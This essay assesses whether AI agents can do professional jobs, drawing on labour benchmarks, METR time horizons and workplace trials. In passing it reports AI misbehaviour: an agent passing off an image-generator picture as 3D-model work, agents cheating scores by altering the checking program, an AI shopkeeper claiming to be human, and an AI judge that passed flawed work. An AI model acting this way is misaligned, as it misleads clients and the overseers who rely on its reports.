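If every agent fails, the formula uses the professional's price, which leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempts and on checking the work. Both can be large when most attempts fail. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, a client who tried it first on all of them would avoid paying a professional about $100 per project on average (15.8% of $633). Each attempt could cost up to $150, though many would cost less. At a 41.3% success rate, the average saving would be about $261, enough to change the decision for expensive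 projects but not for one with the median price of $200.

### A floor plan with a fake picture

One project is a bathroom redesign. The client supplied site photographs, measurements and a scanned floor plan from a land registry, and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. An architect normally makes such pictures from a 3D model of the room, so that they match the plan.

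GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed 3D model than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its work as finished either.

The picture alone could easily have fooled a client. To find the problem, someone has to open the 3D file in the right program and examine the geometry. This is also hard for an AI judge, because operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

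The Center for AI Safety built and tested such a judge, an AI agent that opens both sets of files, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the AI's work is acceptable. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human judges' 3.3%. It then gave two newer models much higher scores than the human judges did. GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, 2.9 times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 scored 18.8%, 2.3 times the human figure. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It is therefore useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

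The size of the error also matters to a company that wants to use one AI agent to check another. The judge's threshold worked on older models, which often failed in obvious ways, but not on newer ones. A company that tested its automated checks on last year's agents could have the same problem, and would not discover it unless people inspected some of the work.

### The figure for Claude Fable 5.2

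Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 41.3% appears in a table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the model's predecessor.

Anthropic does not name the judges on that page or describe the scaffold, time limit or budget, and it refers readers to a separate technical document for its methods, so it is unclear whether the setup matches July's. Scale Labs runs the human evaluations for the index and accepts requests to test models, so it may have scored this one too.

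All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), which suggests that the scores cover the full set. The index's makers keep 230 of the projects private, so Anthropic probably needed their cooperation to get them.

The figures are also unlikely to come from an automated judge as lenient as the one the Center for AI Safety built. If they did, human judges would give Fable 5.2 only about 14% to 18% and Fable 5.1 between 6% and 8%. Fable 5.1 would then score about half of what human judges gave the older Fable 5, which is possible but would be surprising for a newer version. The figures might come from a better automated judge, or from human judges who missed flaws in more polished work.

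If the scores are roughly right, the increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance. With 240 projects, the margin of error around 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, and Fable 5.2 passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, a gain of about 23 points. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could be chance. A different setup could account for part of Fable 5.2's improvement. Anthropic describes the model as able to work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, which would help more in a test with a generous budget.

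### Other tests of professional work

Three other tests cover more of what happens in offices. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price list. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Agents' Last Exam, led by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and an associated foundation, includes tasks such as finding out why a payment system is failing or calculating legal fees from a billing register. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives the latest results.

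| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, with revisions to make them harder | Professional workflows from 55 sub-industries |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 | 122 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | None given |
| Grading | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | Software checks the result against a hidden reference |
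| Top score | 41.3% (November 2026, reported by Anthropic) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 45.9% (autumn 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6's score on APEX-Agents are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since released several generations of better models. In February, GDPval was already the closest of the three older tests to its ceiling. Its 74% combines the 60% of tasks where judges preferred the AI's work with the 14% they called a tie, so it is comparable in form to the automation rate. But GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, which AI does better than the 3D models and animations in the Remote Labor Index.

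The method of grading also affects what a score means. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Agents' Last Exam avoids this problem by using tasks whose results software can check, which makes grading consistent but limits the kinds of work it can include. With partial credit, the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 77.4%, but it fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. The completion rate is more relevant to an employer, since someone has to find and correct the errors in the remaining tasks.

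Web access can make a test easier than the work it represents. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent that can search the web may now be able to look up what happened. APEX-Agents runs without web access. The Remote Labor Index blocks some websites because parts of a few professionals' finished work are online.

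### Whether higher scores show that AI can do a job

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI could do whole jobs. In all three, an agent receives one fixed set of instructions and returns one set of results. It never has to find out what a client really wants, ask for a missing document or respond to the client's criticism. The tasks also leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy. The benchmarks' makers have removed confidential and personal details, which may simplify the data.

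APEX-Agents makes its tasks somewhat more realistic by including irrelevant files, such as documents about other clients and half-finished projects. The other two tests supply only what the agent needs. Brand and Burnham considered supplying only what is needed more realistic for freelance projects, which come with less context than office work. They expected higher scores to lead to a change like the one coding agents brought to programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

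When they wrote this, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. The rise to 41.3% does not refute their argument, which is about what the test leaves out, because the test has not changed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, writing that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. The rise does undermine confidence that AI will remain poor at self-contained projects. For a company that already buys animations or floor plans from freelancers, the index is fairly direct evidence of how well AI can do that work.

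Even for freelance work, the test skips the difficult step of getting missing files and clarifying the brief. The professionals who supplied the briefs and files had already finished the projects, and the researchers went back to them when something was missing or unclear, so an agent starts with everything it needs. In a comparable test of payables work, the agent would receive a month's invoices with every matching order and delivery record, and would produce a reconciled ledger without having to chase a missing document.

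The mix of projects is another reason for caution. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is its best model for 3D design, hardware, animation and video, all prominent in the index. If most of the improvement came from these skills, it is weak evidence of how well the model does office work such as accounts payable. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the score by type of project, so nobody outside the company can check where the improvement came from.

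Tests with scattered or incomplete information would be better evidence about office jobs, and Snorkel AI lists several. The best models pass 30.5% of tasks in its test of insurance underwriting, 27.8% in manufacturing decisions and 18.4% in revenue operations, where agents also have to update business records. Fable 5.2 is not among the leading models listed for any of these tests and may not have taken them. The low scores are consistent with Brand and Burnham's view that messy surroundings make work harder for AI. However, the tests differ from the Remote Labor Index in many other ways, and the top score in legal work, where the evidence also matters, is 46%.

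A success rate of 41.3% could still be high enough for companies to give agents more access. If a company can easily discard the failures, it may be worth letting an agent try every project. The company would have to check all the results, because it would not know in advance which were acceptable.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an article by an early tester in the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but its definition of AGI excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. Epoch AI has since tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for an employee.

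## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can finish

Scores on tests of paid work have risen, but a score of 41.3% can't be turned into a date. METR's time horizon is easier to project forward because it is measured in hours of human work and has grown fairly steadily for years. In May 2026 METR estimated that the best model it had tested had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", or two working days. If that growth continued, the horizon would reach a week, then a month, then a year, at dates between 2026 and 2030. It is much less clear that an agent with such a horizon could hold a job.

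### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests agents on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how it determines a task's length. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

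An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to them, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. One way to write such a curve is:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^β)

Here p(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *T*₅₀ is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

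A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. So the agent in Clinton's example, which had been running for a couple of weeks, did not necessarily have a two-week horizon, or even a two-hour one.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one 1,000-hour task. By that standard, a payables clerk's year is mostly short tasks, with some longer ones such as a dispute that lasts weeks. An agent would not need a 2,000-hour horizon to do most of that work.

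### The results so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for the main models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Released 2022 | 30 seconds |
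| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. To find a model's limit, METR needs both tasks that the model fails and tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its confidence interval is very wide. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because only five of the 31 long tasks had measured times after METR (2026) enlarged the set in January.

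The January update also put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though that figure is sensitive to the mix of tasks. Other recent estimates are closer to four months.

METR has since tried to extend the measurement in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. In one task, METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful. Designing evaluations is part of the staff's own work, so this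 is fairly direct evidence about one real job.

### From two days to a year

If the horizon starts at *T*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Starting from 16 hours, task length must double 1.3 times to reach a 40-hour week, 3.4 times to reach a 167-hour month and 7.0 times to reach a 2,000-hour year. The table shows how long that would take at three doubling times, counting from 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview. The longest doubling time, 207 days, is close to the original seven-month estimate.

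| Doubling time | 40-hour week | 167-hour month | 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 months (September 2026) | 10 months (March 2027) | 20 months (January 2028) |
| Four months | 5 months (October 2026) | 14 months (June 2027) | 28 months (September 2028) |
| 207 days | 9 months (February 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) | 47 months (April 2030) |

This arithmetic is not a forecast, because it starts from a lower bound and assumes the doubling time stays constant for up to seven doublings. An error in the starting point matters less than one in the doubling time. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date comes one doubling sooner, which is three to seven months. The choice of doubling time moves the date for a year's work by more than two years.

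Two of the table's dates for tasks that take a 40-hour week have already passed. The closest thing to a check is Benjamin Todd's estimate, relayed by Naam, that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd also extrapolated, using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, so his estimate cannot confirm the table.

### Time horizons at higher success rates

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord's constant-failure-rate model gives a simple way to estimate how much shorter the tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every point in a task, with progress measured in human working time. The chance of success is then:

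0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes and 18% of tasks that take 40 hours. Raising reliability from 50% to 99% on tasks of the same length requires the 50% horizon to grow about 69-fold, or 6.1 doublings. This delays the dates in the table by about 18 months at the 89-day rate, 24 months at the four-month rate and 42 months at the slowest rate. At four months per doubling, an agent that does a month-long task with 99% reliability would arrive in mid-2029 instead of mid-2027.

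The measured results look worse than Ord's model predicts. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 5 hours for Mythos Preview, but the Forecasting Research Institute gave it as 3 hours and 6 minutes, and Naam gives it as 4 hours. The shortfall is larger still if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. A logistic curve through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% reaches 99% at only about 4 minutes, compared with 14 minutes in Ord's model. Neither 99% figure is a measurement. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

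Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's model treats tasks of equal length as equally risky. If failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, a firm can find out which kinds the agent does reliably and give it only those. This would help with routine invoices, but not with an unfamiliar kind of dispute.

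### Whether longer work is harder for AI

All these projections assume that work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this assumption on the Remote Labor Index. It grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and compared the success rates of the three models it tested in July. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the center concluded that time-horizon analysis does not suit the index.

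The models had completed only 15, 20 and 38 projects, so each group has only a few successes. A gentle decline could go unnoticed in such a small sample, but one as steep as in METR's software tasks would probably have been visible.

This is probably because the kind of work matters more than its length. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game among the tasks that are quick for a professional but still beyond the models. Yet some digital art and coding that would take a person hours takes the models minutes. Longer tasks may still be harder within a single kind of work, as the Center for AI Safety accepts for coding. But a company can't use a horizon measured on software to decide which parts of a mixed job an agent can do. In accounts payable, for example, a five-minute call to an annoyed supplier may be harder for an agent than a week of matching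 invoices to orders.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, from data that were often less robust than METR's own. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of office work were a hundredth of its 16-hour software horizon, it would be about 10 minutes. At four months per doubling, that work would lag software by a little over two years.

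### What the tasks leave out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the sample of human testers was small and biased, and that the tasks were unrealistic, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software must be able to score every task, which rules out much that depends on judgement. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource efficiently, and few have severe consequences for a mistake.

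Witkin's conclusion goes too far for programming, where the same method has tracked a very large improvement across many models. The conclusion is more convincing for whole jobs, and METR largely agrees. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and have no clear measure of success. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

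The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold overstatement of human times would by itself delay the dates by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate, without changing the doubling time.

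Cheating is another source of error. An agent may get a passing score without doing the work, for example by changing the program that checks it. METR uses keyword searches and AI models to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss makes the estimated horizon too long. An employer would have the same problem when an agent reports a task as finished, and would often have no scoring program to inspect.

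*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

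A logistic curve through the two rates for each period gives a rough time horizon for this work. The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, so it doubled roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's agents seem to have improved a lot on longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. These estimates are crude because each curve rests on two points. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

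Naam's analysis supports the figure for 80% success. He calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The tenfold difference between experts and newcomers could explain much of that gap, but not all of it. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. If he is right, reliable AI employees will take longer to arrive than any fixed adjustment to METR's figures would suggest.

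### Whether AI is shortening the doubling time

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before points in the other direction. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the passages of METR's report that thezvi reprints, the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

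METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this number very uncertain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

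Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted much of METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

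Critics also question METR's independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models. The criticism in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) is that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation, because companies decide who gets access.

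The public data are consistent with a smaller effect. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in a comment (*dprkay's Shortform*) on the forum LessWrong and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

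Anthropic's rivals do not show the same change. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. Even so, Anthropic's own analysis gives a figure close to METR's. thezvi reports an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28).

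Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company did not think its models had reached this threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

If the pace of progress doubled and the effect carried over fully to time horizons, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and growing from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour work year would take 14 months instead of 28. Across METR's range of speedups, it would take from 21 months (at 1.3 times the pace) to 9 months (at 3 times). The speedup might apply only to Anthropic's unreleased models, in which case other firms would benefit later, when Anthropic sells those models or competitors match them.

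If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the doubling time will keep shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, which is impossible in practice. METR's early data did not support such a curve. A steady exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Those data predate the acceleration at Anthropic, so they cannot show whether the pattern has since changed.

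Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, may already be ahead of the table on some work. According to METR's assessment, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic reported that the model solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The table's fastest row doesn't reach a month-long horizon until March 2027. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic.

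## Trials that give an AI a job inside an organisation

Benchmarks and time horizons measure how AI performs on work that someone has already divided into separate tasks. A few organisations have instead tried AI on their own work and judged the results as an employer would. Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, in November, and that even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

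### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The trial developed from an experiment in February, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI agents on his own job. Epoch described the method as choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as AI improves. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

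By October, Epoch had expanded the trial to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each task has a rubric that lists the criteria Epoch would use to judge a human employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. The models have to gather context themselves, whereas agents on the Remote Labor Index receive everything they need at the start.

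*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. For instance, when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, even though it had many examples to follow. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

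Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work.

Epoch had already removed chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the trial will always consist of tasks that AI cannot yet do. Models could then keep failing every task in the trial while taking over more of Epoch's work.

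The November result calls for similar caution. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index but still missed Epoch's standard. A model could improve from meeting 65% of a rubric to meeting 95% and still fall short. The result is good evidence that the best models could not yet replace Epoch's staff, but weak evidence about how long that will remain true.

Epoch is also an unusual employer. It chose the tasks, wrote the rubrics and judged the work. Its staff study AI for a living and probably know how to get good results from an agent, so an ordinary firm might do worse with the same model. But planning a research project is probably harder than much routine office work. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are not enough to show which effect would be larger in, for example, an accounts payable team.

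### Simulated companies

A simulated company lets researchers give many agents the same work without putting a real business at risk. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a mock software firm with a chat service, shared files and a code repository, and had AI models play the agent's colleagues. The best agent initially completed 24% of the 175 tasks, and one using a newer model completed about 30% in 2025. Those agents are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

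Much better models score lower on GDPx, a newer and apparently much harder simulation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, released it on 2 November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completes only 12% of the assignments, which come from eleven fields and usually have an eight-hour limit. In a finance example, a fund buys roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would.

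Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. Models do far better in Snorkel AI's test of legal work, so the result depends heavily on the assignments. SemiAnalysis also notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. GDPx came out a week before Fable 5.2, so its first results cover models that Fable 5.2 soon overtook.

### A shop run by an AI model

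Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they called Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This was a whole job, though a very small one, whereas Epoch gave its models separate pieces of several jobs. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and had to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

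Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Anthropic's internal chat system and control prices. It had a continuing role, a simple form of memory and considerable freedom, so it was closer to the AI employee in Clinton's forecast than most commercial agents of the time. Its performance was also easy to judge by whether the shop made money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that employees goaded Claudius, the AI running it, into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop and that the company "would not hire" it. Anthropic thought most of the failures could be fixed, some with a better setup and others with better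 models.

Results from a second phase, published in December 2025, partly supported this. Using newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and new tools, the business became profitable and opened in New York and London, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the improvement cannot be credited to either alone.

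Although the AI shopkeeper made a profit, The Decoder reports that it remained open to manipulation and still made legal errors and erratic decisions. An owner who looked only at the accounts could easily have missed these problems. The customers were also unusual, because many worked for the company that made the model and some tried to trick it for fun. The shop was therefore a hard test of whether the AI could refuse a bad deal, but it showed little about whether the AI could survive in an ordinary market.

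In an informal trial in November 2026, the writer behind One Useful Thing gave a much vaguer instruction. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and it proposed prices and a marketing plan. This took far more initiative than Claudius needed to stock a vending machine, but the launch is little evidence of whether the model could keep customers for a year.

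### Research without a known answer

Giving an agent research to do tests whether it can pursue a goal when nobody can specify the steps in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test this called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a high-quality paper that has not yet been published, so it cannot look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade what the agent produces.

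The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

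Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also had their own answers in mind, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach, though few people could have judged the work better. A newer model might do better. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 solves most of a set of month-long research tasks suggests it could, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and we do not know how open-ended the tasks were. A shadow evaluation of Mythos 5.2 would be more informative than either result.

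Between August and October 2026, AI agents doing research work at OpenAI succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's report on the company's own measurements, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). They did worst at writing the code that runs and serves models. These results make it harder to conclude that AI can now do the engineering but not the thinking. A plausible explanation for the low engineering scores is that changing a large system many people depend on requires much more complex engineering than a self-contained experiment. If so, an agent that builds a new tool well may still be a poor choice to maintain a company's existing ones.

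### Working with people and working alone

AI can be very useful to an employee long before it can replace one, because the employee supplies whatever the AI lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. The figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

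These figures are remarkable for agents that complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and staff who build AI may overrate it. The researchers also do not need an agent to succeed every time, because they can choose its tasks, notice when it goes wrong and discard bad results. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

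Controlled experiments have had less favourable results, at least with older tools. In METR's first study, AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). METR began a larger study that August but considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

In a pilot it described on 30 November 2026 in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. Because everyone had AI, the pilot measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much AI helps compared with none. The task also has an unusually clear goal,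 which is to make the script run faster. A large gain on it would not show that either model could decide which script was worth improving.

People who know little about a task may gain more from AI than experts do. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its employees, none of them robotics experts, a robot dog and a series of tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a team that could use Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than a team that had only the internet. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to the people.

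These studies suggest that giving an accounts payable clerk an AI agent may be a good investment well before replacing the clerk with one is. The security risk begins when the clerk starts using the agent.

### Where a job fails when the tasks succeed

Lee points out that in real workplaces the goal may change halfway through a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. The trials suggest several ways an agent can do the separate tasks and still fail at the job.

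Unclear goals cause some of the best-documented failures. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. More intelligent models do not necessarily handle unclear goals better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. His view rests on impressions, not a controlled test, but it fits what Epoch found. A finance manager who tells an agent to "sort out" a supplier might want it to pay the supplier, dispute the bill or find a replacement, and a human clerk would usually know which.

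Memory over weeks is harder to assess because most trials are too short. In one run on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, according to the June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but this doesn't show that it got better at the job over that time. Epoch tests this kind of learning with a complex board game, and the July edition of *The Epoch Brief* says the results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience, although a board game is very different from office work. Claudius could keep notes, but notes help only if an agent records the right things and consults them at the right time. For example, a payables agent would have to remember in March that a supplier had promised a credit in January.

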